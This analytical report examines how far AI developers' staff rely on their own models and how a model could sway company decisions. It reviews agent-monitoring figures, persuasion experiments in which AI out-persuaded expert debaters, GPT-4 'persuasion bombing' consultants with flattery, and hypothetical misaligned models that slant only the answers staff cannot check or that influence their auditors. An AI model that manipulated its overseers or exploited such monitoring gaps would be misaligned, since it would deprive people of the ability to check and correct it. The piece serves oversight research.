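A human supervises all AL4 work, but the model makes most of the choices along the way. If a researcher asks for a comparison of two training methods and gets back finished experiments with a conclusion, she has handed over the choice of test data and the decision about when to stop, as well as the labour. The index doesn't show how carefully she then examines the result. Anthropic's own models made the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, which may contain no trace of a researcher reading a result closely and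 finding nothing wrong. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed third-party evaluators with access comparable to its employees', so outsiders may eventually be able to check.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

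OpenAI also found that, over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is good evidence that researchers don't just start an agent and accept its output, though the other successful tasks finished without any intervention. An intervention isn't necessarily a check, since a researcher may just be supplying a missing file or changing her mind. More seriously, OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome its automated classifier couldn't determine, and those are probably the tasks where a researcher would find it hardest to spot a wrong answer.

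Anthropic asked Claude agents to find out whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one, and let them design every experiment themselves. A score of zero meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Most research questions don't come with a scoring rule, so somebody has to judge the answer.

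Anthropic also tested whether models could suggest better next steps than its researchers chose. It found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and had various models suggest a next step based on the work up to that point. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, compared the suggestions with the researcher's choice. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. On a second set of 127 moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. A researcher who always followed the model would therefore do better in the first kind of situation and usually gain nothing, or lose, in the second, and she wouldn't know at the time which kind she was in. The results support using the model as a source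 of alternatives rather than deferring to it.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Anthropic's June report a "bait and switch" because it showed faster coding under human direction, not a system that improves itself. He has a point about self-improvement. But influence through staff assumes that humans are still in charge, and how much they check the model's work matters more than whether the model could work without them.

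### Safety work

Anthropic says in its prospectus that its engineers also use Claude to automate evaluations and safety audits, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. If a developer relies on one model to assess the next, a flaw in the first can affect whether staff trust the second.

Safety work may even involve more AI than other research does. In a sample week in July 2026, safety took about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research, but about 12% of the computing power used for research that AI itself carried out. AI's share of safety computing was therefore about twice its share of all research computing. These figures cover only one week, and The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* notes that Anthropic counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability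 equally. The figures also measure computing power rather than judgement, so people may still have made every important safety decision.

Anthropic has published figures on how it monitors its agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and the company had 5,300 employees by the end of September. An automatic monitor screens each agent's actions before they take effect. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked over 20,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system checks records of finished work and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of these reach a human, roughly one in 2,000, so people depend on software to pick the right ones.

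A monitor built to screen actions seems poorly suited to catching slanted advice, which becomes an action only when a person follows it. Some arrangement like this is still unavoidable because no one could read everything, and a company that screens every action does far more than one that screens none.

### Executives

The companies' usage figures are a much better measure of how much code models write than of how much they advise executives. The companies count merged lines of code, agent hours and tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). An executive who asks a chatbot whether to release a product in March or June would add almost nothing to any of these counts.

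OpenAI addresses leadership most directly, saying that people still choose what its research should focus on and which findings to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. When it sorted its coding agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the tokens. This is weak evidence about how much its models influence strategy, because a recommendation to cancel a project takes one sentence while the project's code might run to thousands of lines. OpenAI was also measuring coding agents in its research organisation, and an executive would more naturally ask a chatbot about strategy.

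Executives may defer to their models less than engineers do. Anthropic says that Claude still falls well short of people in choosing goals, and it describes deciding what a team should build next quarter as work for its most senior staff. Engineers can also run code to see whether it works, but executives have no such test for a strategy. They may therefore trust the model less, or they may trust it with no way to find out that it was wrong. Nadella's remark about thinking with AI is direct testimony from the head of a large AI developer, but it doesn't connect a model's advice to any particular decision about strategy, hiring or policy.

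A model can also influence executives who don't consult it. Anthropic's non-technical employees have personal agents that watch their email and calendars, turn messages into to-do lists and prepare briefs on the purpose of coming meetings, according to Inc. Russia. A brief has some influence on what people discuss in the meeting. Anthropic also reports that its employees' work with highly capable models has produced far more ideas and initiatives than it can pursue. Its leaders then have to choose among proposals that models helped to develop but that colleagues present as their own.

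In April 2026, the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at the prices it charges customers, overtook its monthly spending on staff, excluding stock-based pay. (The company's actual cost is lower if it charges customers more than Claude costs to run.) Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making "closing the loop", in which each Claude helps build the next, the core of the business plan, and as warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Leaders who believe this have a strong reason to extend internal use even where checking has fallen behind. Very few people make such choices. The company's seven founders will together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and four of them can decide an ordinary one, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The usage figures don't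 show how these few people use Claude privately, which could matter more than how thousands of engineers use it.

For most kinds of work, the evidence on how much people use AI is better than the evidence on how much they check:

| Kind of work | How far staff use AI | How far people check | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Claude writes over 80% of merged lines at Anthropic; AI generates 75% of new code at Google | Engineers direct and approve the code, but how closely they read it is unclear | Good on volume, though self-reported; weak on checking |
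| Experiment design | Agents designed every experiment in one Anthropic project; Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development of all kinds | People choose the problems; they stepped in on over half of OpenAI's successful 4–8 hour tasks | Fair, but AI systems made many of the ratings |
| Interpreting results | Agents diagnose failed training runs and analyse experiments | OpenAI says people judge which results to pursue | Weak, because OpenAI's success rates leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes |
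| Safety assessment | Claude helps with evaluations and audits at Anthropic; automated systems monitor its agents | About 50 of the 100,000 records flagged each week reach a person | Detailed on monitoring; weak on evaluations and audits |
| Corporate strategy | Agents prepare meeting briefs; Nadella describes thinking with AI | OpenAI says people set priorities and decide on deployment | Weak; mostly general statements, and the usage figures miss executives' own conversations with models |

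## Can an AI system persuade well-informed professionals?

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. This is one of the few claims in this dispute that an experiment can test. They made a similar prediction about forecasting events such as elections. They argued that some error in these tasks is unavoidable because chance affects the outcome, and that trained people already perform close to the limit. In their view, chess is different because people lose to computers mainly by being slower.

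Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, agrees that some error is unavoidable but sees no reason to set the limit at the best humans. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, he writes that someone who had only seen their native village could hardly have predicted Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan. Larger populations produce more extreme talents, he argues, and people with better tools then surpass them. He adds that there is no particular reason evolution would have pushed human abilities to the highest level possible.

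In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never tied human ability to biology. People's abilities depend on their tools, including AI, so a better AI system can also make the people it is compared with more capable. They also argue that forecasting is unlike chess, where large amounts of computation give a machine a decisive advantage in speed. In their view, a trained team with simple software can already forecast almost as accurately as possible. They make no separate argument about persuasion.

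The reply about tools makes the prediction harder to test. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique published a year after the original essay, objects that if AI is compared with a person who can use AI, any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the person. A fundraiser who pasted in a chatbot's replies would be as persuasive as the chatbot, so comparing the two would not measure the fundraiser's own ability. The prediction means little unless the trained humans write their own arguments.

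### The 2026 experiments

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison of this kind in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. They work at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced AI), Stanford and the London School of Economics. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They preregistered each experiment, filing their plans before collecting any data.

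The first three experiments measured opinions. Each participant rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a human or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated the position again. Participants didn't know whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The researchers told these models to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research.

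The researchers also tried hard to find and motivate good human persuaders. All but the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters chose the ten positions by voting on which they could argue best, and had three weeks' notice. The table shows how many points each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved it. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

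| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Points moved | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Representative sample of UK online workers | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 selected laypeople | Roughly the top 10% of 1,154 entrants in a four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | Staff of a UK fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
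| 56 elite debaters | At least semi-finalists in a major international competition, including four world champions; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Two further four-hour sessions with a coaching tool | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them. They could also see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point in their place. They improved by only 1.0 point, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. (The AI's lead of 4.1 points over the coached debaters counts only AI conversations from the same experiment. Measured that way, its lead before coaching was 6.0 points.)

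The researchers found no sign that these averages hid a few exceptionally persuasive people. Of their 318 estimates for individual persuaders in the first two experiments, the highest, for a coached debater, was 4.0 points below the AI average. The AI systems were also more persuasive on all ten policy positions.

The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among participants who knew relatively much about the issue, at 5.4 points, than among those who knew relatively little, at 7.0 points. These figures only compare AI with human persuaders, so they don't show how far well-informed participants moved in total. They do suggest that AI's advantage isn't limited to people who know little about an issue, although a member of the public who is relatively well informed about a policy may still know much less than a specialist.

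### Why the AI systems won

The most likely explanation for the AI systems' lead is the volume of information they provided. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each, while the AI systems produced 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this explanation by limiting the AI systems to the debaters' typical length and speed. The AI's lead over the coached debaters, who were the best-prepared humans, then fell to 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6).

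The participants' ratings support this account. The slowed systems scored about 12 points lower for the strength of their arguments and for how much they had taught, but only 6 or 7 points lower for being enjoyable to talk to and for making participants feel understood. The researchers also counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. The AI systems averaged about 37 at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

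The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number did, and participants mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Whether they felt a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong. In a summary of an earlier study, reproduced in *AI Companion Piece* on the blog thezvi, Hackenburg also credits dense information with most of the gains in persuasion and adds that making models more persuasive made them less accurate. Tailoring messages to the individual added less than one percentage point.

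But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies they still made fewer than five, yet they tied with a slowed AI that made 12. The slowed AI differed from the normal one in both length and speed, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Long, instant replies may have worked partly by leaving participants less time to think of objections. The chat software also stopped the human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for an answer, which may have slowed them more than ordinary messaging would.

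Even so, the result weakens the reasoning behind Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. They accepted that machines beat people at chess through speed, but they counted persuasion among the tasks that people already perform near the limit of what is possible. In typed conversations between strangers, trained humans fell well short of that limit, and speed seems to be a large part of the reason.

### Charity and self-interest

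People give up nothing by changing their minds about a policy in a survey, so the first three experiments didn't test whether AI can get people to act against their own interests. In the fourth, which came closer, the researchers gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, each participant talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers, or to an AI about a neutral topic. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

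Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average (1.5 to 11.6), and people who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more (16.6 to 26.0). Claude's lead over the canvassers was 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1). In *Import AI 462*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives the lead as 10.8 percentage points, a figure from the version of the paper published in June. He takes the experiments to mean that if AI can out-persuade people, those who control AI can change society.

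The donors acted against their self-interest in the narrow sense that they ended up with less money, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected that sense in their original essay. In a passage that *AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes, they discuss an earlier test in which models persuaded people to donate a £20 bonus to charity. They pointed out that people often donate voluntarily, and concluded that such tests don't necessarily show whether AI could persuade anyone to do something dangerous. A test with £1 at stake is even weaker evidence. Someone who gives 20 pence to a children's charity after learning what the money buys may be acting on values she already held.

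The prediction therefore hasn't been disproved, mainly because the experiment didn't really test it. A fair test would have AI systems and trained humans ask people for something they clearly don't want to give, such as agreement to a contract that leaves them worse off. The researchers would also have to make sure nobody was actually harmed, which may be why such tests are rare.

Even if the prediction is true, it gives an AI company less protection than it seems to. An executive who moves a launch from June to March doesn't believe he is acting against his own interests, and he may be right, since an early launch could earn him a bonus. A misaligned model would mostly need staff to choose one reasonable-looking option over another, and would seldom need them to sacrifice anything. The opinions in the first three experiments are closer to such a choice than an act of self-harm would be.

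### From survey participants to an AI company's staff

None of the experiments cited here tested the staff of an AI developer. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited people who take part in online studies for pay, and had them discuss UK policy with an unfamiliar AI system. A researcher at an AI company differs from these participants in some ways that should make her harder to persuade and in others that might make her easier to persuade.

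A researcher at the developer is better able to check a model's claims than participants in a 14-minute conversation were. If a model claims that one training method gives better results than another, she can open the records or rerun a small experiment, and she will trust the model less if the claim turns out to be false. She also has much more reason to check than the participants did, because a bad choice could waste a month of computing and damage her reputation.

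She also knows that she is talking to an AI system. This may help less than people expect, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But a researcher who has spent months watching a model make the same kinds of mistake knows far more than someone who has only seen a label. This plausibly makes her more resistant, at least on subjects where she has seen the model fail.

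The volume of information has the opposite effect. Participants didn't ask for 37 factual claims, but a researcher who consults a model usually wants as much relevant information as it can supply. She could read 37 claims in a few minutes, but checking them all at five minutes each would take about three hours. She will probably check only the few that look doubtful, and a persuasive false claim is unlikely to be among them.

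A company could limit this by requiring models to give short answers when staff consult them about important decisions. The experiment with slowed AI suggests that this would help only partly. Slowing the AI systems brought them down to the level of the coached debaters, who still moved opinion by almost 10 points. Staff would also resist the rule, because they use models to get thorough answers quickly.

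At full speed, the AI systems achieved an average shift of about 13 points, which would not overturn a firm conviction. Suppose an executive's support for launching in March rather than June is 20 out of 100. A 13-point shift would raise it to 33, and he would still choose June. If he started at 45, he would end at 58 and choose March. A model's arguments therefore matter most when people are close to undecided. Some of those decisions are unimportant because the options are about equally good. But sometimes people are undecided only because they can't foresee the consequences, and those decisions could matter a great deal.

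Changing someone's opinion doesn't always change their behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues note that in earlier work an AI system's effects on attitudes and on actions could be unrelated, and that conversations full of facts were less effective at getting people to take political action. For the donation experiment, they therefore had Claude explain concretely what a donation would achieve instead. The gap between opinion and action may be narrower for a company's staff, because a researcher who becomes convinced that one method is better is usually about to choose a method anyway.

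Staff also lack the protection the general public gets from limited exposure. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a persuasive AI system may never reach the people it is meant to persuade, and that outside a paid study it is hard to keep someone in a 14-minute conversation. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's observation in 2025 that AI had not been used to manipulate elections in the way many had predicted. Inside an AI company, employees start conversations with the system themselves and return to them all day. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the possibility that a misaligned system could sway the people who audit it.

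The AI systems in these experiments were instructed to persuade, so the results measure how well they can persuade, not how likely they are to try without instructions. The results still weaken the argument that staff are safe because a model couldn't out-argue an expert. A developer could measure the risk among its own staff by testing whether models can sway a choice between two training methods that its senior researchers consider equally good. Each volunteer would consult a model with hidden instructions to favour one method, with half the group assigned to each method. If the volunteers' choices followed the instructions, the models would have influence over a real research decision. The volunteers would have to agree beforehand to some deception, and the company would have to tell them afterwards which advice had been slanted.

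### Short and long contact

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, argued that the length of contact matters more than the brilliance of any single argument. She reasoned that evolution would have selected against people who were easily manipulated by strangers, so a short conversation with someone they don't trust should rarely change how people act in important matters. The evidence she had was consistent with this. Political canvassing in the United States seemed to have little or no effect, and only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017.

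Barnes expected long contact to be much more powerful than brief contact. Friends and partners probably influence people's views far more than advertisements do, but a human persuader can spend that much time with only a few people, while an AI system can do so with everyone. She describes an assistant that gives its user correct and relevant information about daily life, which he can check. He comes to trust it more than he trusts his friends on questions he can't check, and lets it summarise the news for him. She gave a 30% chance that such an assistant would be technically possible at least a year before AI systems capable of long-term strategic planning, though she called her numbers "very made-up". She also guessed that persuasion was perhaps a tenth as large a threat as more standard failures of alignment.

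Staff at an AI company are in much the same position as this user. An engineer sees every day that the model's code works, and may then trust its opinion on which project to fund. This inference is weak even if the model is honest, because a model that programs well may still have poor judgement about strategy. If the model is misaligned, the inference could fail completely, since the model could slant only the answers that staff can't check. Some employees already let a model filter what they see, as Anthropic's non-technical staff do when their agents prepare briefs for meetings.

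In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants, and the results support Barnes's doubts about short contact. Five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same positions again. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), which is indistinguishable from zero. People from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after the first, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect of either Claude or the canvassers on how much people gave.

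This is less reassuring for people who use a model every day. Barnes observes that persuasion doesn't have to be permanent if the person trusts the persuader above other sources and comes back before the effect wears off. An employee who discusses the same research plan with a model every week might never go long enough without it for the effect to fade. That depends on how quickly the effect fades, and a single follow-up months later can't show whether most of it disappeared within a day or lasted for weeks.

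Repeated contact could also make people more resistant. An employee who consults a model for a year has many chances to notice its errors and may learn which of its arguments to discount. Many of Hackenburg and colleagues' participants came back for several sessions, but within each experiment they discussed a different issue every time, so little can be learned from the results about months of pressure on one question. The researchers list the effect of repeated conversations as a subject for future work. None of the studies cited here measured whether months of daily use make professionals easier or harder to persuade.

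Some people have come to harm after longer use of chatbots. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites suicides that people have linked to chatbots, including that of a Belgian man who had talked to one for weeks. It also cites a man whom a Replika chatbot may have encouraged to try to kill Queen Elizabeth II. These acts were much more clearly against self-interest than a small donation. But the links don't establish that the chatbots caused the acts, and the cases offer no comparison with a trained human persuader. The behavior of people in crisis is also a poor guide to how researchers behave at work.

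### When professionals question the answer

Professionals who doubt a model's answer often ask the model to justify it. Kate Kellogg of the MIT Sloan School of Management and her colleagues studied management consultants who did this, according to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. They logged all 4,339 prompts from 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244. The 72 may be only those who tried to check the model's output.

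When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 usually defended it. It first added statistics and other information to support its original conclusion. If the consultant pressed further, it apologised, flattered him and assured him of its effort and openness, but kept the same conclusion. After more questions, it combined claims to credibility, logical argument and friendliness. In one reply, it apologised for the confusion and suggested that the consultant had failed to supply any financial data. Kellogg and her colleagues call this pattern "persuasion bombing".

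The pattern doesn't require the model to have aims of its own. GPT-4 seems to have defended whatever it had said first, so it gained no leverage. It was only partly sycophantic, since it agreed with users in tone but kept to its own conclusion. A consultant could finish the conversation believing he had checked the answer, when he had only collected more arguments from the same source. A misaligned model that had slanted its original answer could slant the justification too. GPT-4 first responded to doubt with a large amount of supporting information, which also seems to have made the AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments so persuasive.

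Stephen Downes, a writer on education and technology, objects that the study used OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023 and that the business problem may not have had a correct answer. He adds that a business student might also defend his approach against a professor's judgement. The model's age limits what the study can show about current systems, which may concede errors more readily or argue for them more skilfully. The second objection is more serious, because persistence is a fault only if the original answer was worse than the alternatives. Walsh writes that the model pushed its suggestions even when they were wrong, but doesn't give a figure for how often this happened.

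Walsh also gives no figure for how many consultants accepted a recommendation they had doubted. The study is therefore better evidence of the arguments a model produces when professionals question it than of how often they give in. Hila Lifshitz of the University of Warwick, a co-author, goes too far in concluding that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", meaning the practice of having a person review an AI system's output. The consultants questioned the model in the same conversation that had produced its recommendation, and a reviewer doesn't have to do that.

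The researchers recommend that employees check facts outside the chat and that companies run separate AI "judges" to criticise a model's output. A judge is less attractive for an AI developer because it might share the model's faults, as Anthropic's automated code reviewer might. Checking outside the chat is easier for the researcher than for the executive, because the researcher can run both training methods on a small scale. The executive's best check may be to ask a colleague who knows the market and hasn't yet read the model's argument.

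## How does routine reliance on AI advice shape decisions?

Most of the advice that an AI company's staff take from models concerns small questions, and nobody disputes it. A researcher asks, reads the answer, perhaps checks part of it, and continues working. One such answer seldom matters much, but a large company acts on a great many of them in a year. Their combined effect depends on how often people follow bad advice and, even more, on whether the bad advice tends to push decisions in the same direction.

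### One recommendation from question to effect

Suppose a researcher has the results of forty small training runs and asks a model which of two methods the company should use next. The model writes a page recommending the first. She reruns one of the calculations, gets the same number, and passes the recommendation to her team leader, who approves a month-long run. The model had already influenced the decision in ways that rerunning the calculation couldn't reveal.

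The AI's advice influenced which options the staff member considered. She could have combined the two methods or waited for more data, but if the advice mentioned neither possibility, she had to think of it herself. Noticing that a good option is missing from a list is much harder than rejecting a bad one that is on it.

The model also reduced forty results to a paragraph. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that language models' summaries changed the sentiment of product reviews in 26.5% of cases. The researchers then picked examples of extreme changes, such as from negative to positive, and had 70 people read either the original reviews or the summaries. People who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the originals. Because the researchers picked extreme examples, the gap shows how much influence a badly slanted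 summary can have, and an ordinary summary would have less. Most of the models were also small, and all of them are now old.

Even a faithful summary depends on choices about how to analyse the data, and competent people choose differently. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports that 29 teams of human researchers who analysed one soccer dataset disagreed about the size and statistical significance of an effect. When 73 teams tested one hypothesis about social policy, they disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) repeated the exercise with AI agents, varying the model and how the prompt framed the task. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), the agents' conclusions varied about as much as those of human teams. Changing the model or its persona shifted the conclusions, even among methodologically sound analyses. An independent AI reviewer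 passed 86% of the reports.

So when the researcher reran the calculation, she confirmed only that the model had done its chosen analysis correctly. A different and equally respectable analysis might have favoured the second method.

The model can also influence what she checks. Suppose three runs favour the second method and the model calls them surprising. She spends an afternoon looking for bugs in those three and finds one. The runs that favoured the first method may contain just as many bugs, but nobody looks for them. She therefore corrects errors that hurt the first method and misses any that help it, even though everything the model wrote may have been true.

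The team leader then hears a recommendation from a researcher he trusts and may never see the page the model wrote. Once the month-long run starts, the company has little reason to try the other method at the same scale, so it may never find out whether the advice was good.

### When people follow advice and when they discount it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting contradictory information. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, as the researcher would if she chose the worse method. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, as she would if the test questions had leaked into the training data and she overlooked this because the model hadn't mentioned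 it.

Someone who follows bad advice might have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, therefore describes a stricter measure that counts only cases where a person first judges correctly and then switches to the system's wrong answer.

*Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, by Shaw and Nave, reports three experiments with 1,372 people on how wrong AI advice affects accuracy. Participants answered questions from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles tend to prompt a quick but wrong answer. They could consult an AI assistant, and did so on more than half of the questions. Hidden instructions determined whether the assistant was right or wrong. In the first experiment, compared with having no assistant, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

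Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in one of these experiments, with 359 participants, people who consulted the assistant followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was correct and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong, so they had only a slight ability to tell good advice from bad. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that consulting the assistant also made people more confident, even when it led them to a wrong answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, which persisted when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate.

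Incentives combined with immediate feedback help people reject faulty AI advice. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, half of the 450 participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned at once whether each answer was right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, this raised the rejection rate for faulty advice from 20% to 42%. A researcher has far more at stake, but she may not learn for months, or ever, whether a recommendation was right.

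By contrast, other research has found that people often distrust an algorithm's advice more than it deserves, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) summarises two papers on this by Dietvorst and colleagues. The 2015 paper found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms outperform human judgement. The 2018 paper found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) cites several more studies that found algorithm aversion.

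People discount AI advice under some conditions and over-rely on it under others. Seeing a system fail makes people discount it. Over-reliance is more likely when people have too much else to attend to, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports from earlier reviews. The effect of time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites one study in which it increased dependence on automation and another in which it reduced it. Explanations can make over-reliance worse, according to *Trusting the Tool*, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation also reduces over-reliance.

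Engineers can test a model's code by running it, but executives have no such test for a strategy, so engineers are better protected from bad advice. Staff will probably learn to distrust models mainly where they can see the mistakes, and those mistakes are the least likely to do lasting harm. Editing is also an unreliable safeguard, because a researcher who changes two lines of a model's research plan may accept the rest more readily after contributing to it.

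### Why direction matters more than the error rate

Even if staff rarely follow bad advice, the total effect could be large or small. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company's staff receive 100,000 recommendations in a year, and 1% of them, or 1,000, are flawed. If staff check half of all recommendations and each check has an 80% chance of catching a flaw, they would catch about 400 of the flawed recommendations and miss about 600.

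Suppose each of the 600 flaws pushes a decision one unit towards either more caution or more speed. If each direction is equally likely and the flaws are independent, most of the pushes cancel, and the net push is typically about √600, or 24 units. If all 600 push towards speed, the company moves 600 units in that direction. The table compares this case with a company that checks everything and with a model that makes a tenth as many errors.

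| Invented case | Flawed recommendations that pass | Typical net push if directions are random | Net push if all go one way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% flawed, half checked | 600 | 24 | 600 |
| 1% flawed, all checked | 200 | 14 | 200 |
| 0.1% flawed, half checked | 60 | 8 | 60 |

A model whose errors all point one way can therefore move the company further than a model that makes ten times as many errors in random directions (60 units against 24). It would match the less accurate model's 24 units with an error rate of only about 0.04%. The errors don't all have to point the same way either. If 55% of the 600 errors favour speed and 45% favour caution, the average net push is 330 minus 270, or 60 units.

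Checking can also reveal that flaws share a direction, if somebody keeps a record. But people who find a mistake usually just fix it, and few would think to note which side it would have favoured. If all 400 flaws that staff caught had favoured speed, anyone who listed them would see the pattern immediately. A 55% lean would be harder to detect. It would produce about 220 caught flaws on one side and 180 on the other, and chance alone produces a split at least that uneven about one year in twenty.

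The example treats every decision as equally important, although one decision to release a model could outweigh thousands of choices about experiments. It also adds pushes together, which makes sense only if they concern the same thing, such as how fast the company moves or how much work it hands to AI. A bias towards one programming language can't be meaningfully added to a bias towards early launches.

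The example may also understate the problem, because it counts only recommendations that a checker could recognise as flawed. The AI analysts reached different conclusions through sound methods. If a model shifted 2% of the 99,000 sound recommendations towards speed by choosing among defensible analyses, that would add 1,980 units, and checkers would find nothing wrong with any of them.

### Do models' errors point the same way?

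Human advisers have biases too, but these vary from person to person. When a company's fifty managers all consult the same model, its biases affect every answer they get. Several studies suggest that models lean in consistent directions, and that models from different companies often lean the same way.

*Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a study led by Esade Business School in Barcelona. In 15,000 simulations, the researchers gave seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, business dilemmas with two possible strategies, such as using technology to automate jobs or to augment the people doing them. The models' choices usually clustered around the same fashionable strategy rather than varying with the details of each case, and often still did when the researchers reworded the question or asked for pros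 and cons. The researchers recommend using models to generate alternatives and find blind spots, while challenging the models' known preferences.

Financial forecasts show a similar pattern. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models gave too much weight to recent performance when forecasting short-term share returns. Their forecasts were also optimistic compared with both past and later returns, and careful prompting didn't stop them from extrapolating. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), a summary of a talk by Green, adds that the models could explain the biases they displayed. A model's ability to explain a bias therefore doesn't show that its advice is free of it.

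Such biases often resemble human ones, since models learn from human writing, but they can be stronger. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, tested models on a standard problem in which a manager must order stock before knowing demand. The models made the same kind of ordering errors as people and adjusted their orders toward recent demand significantly more than people did.

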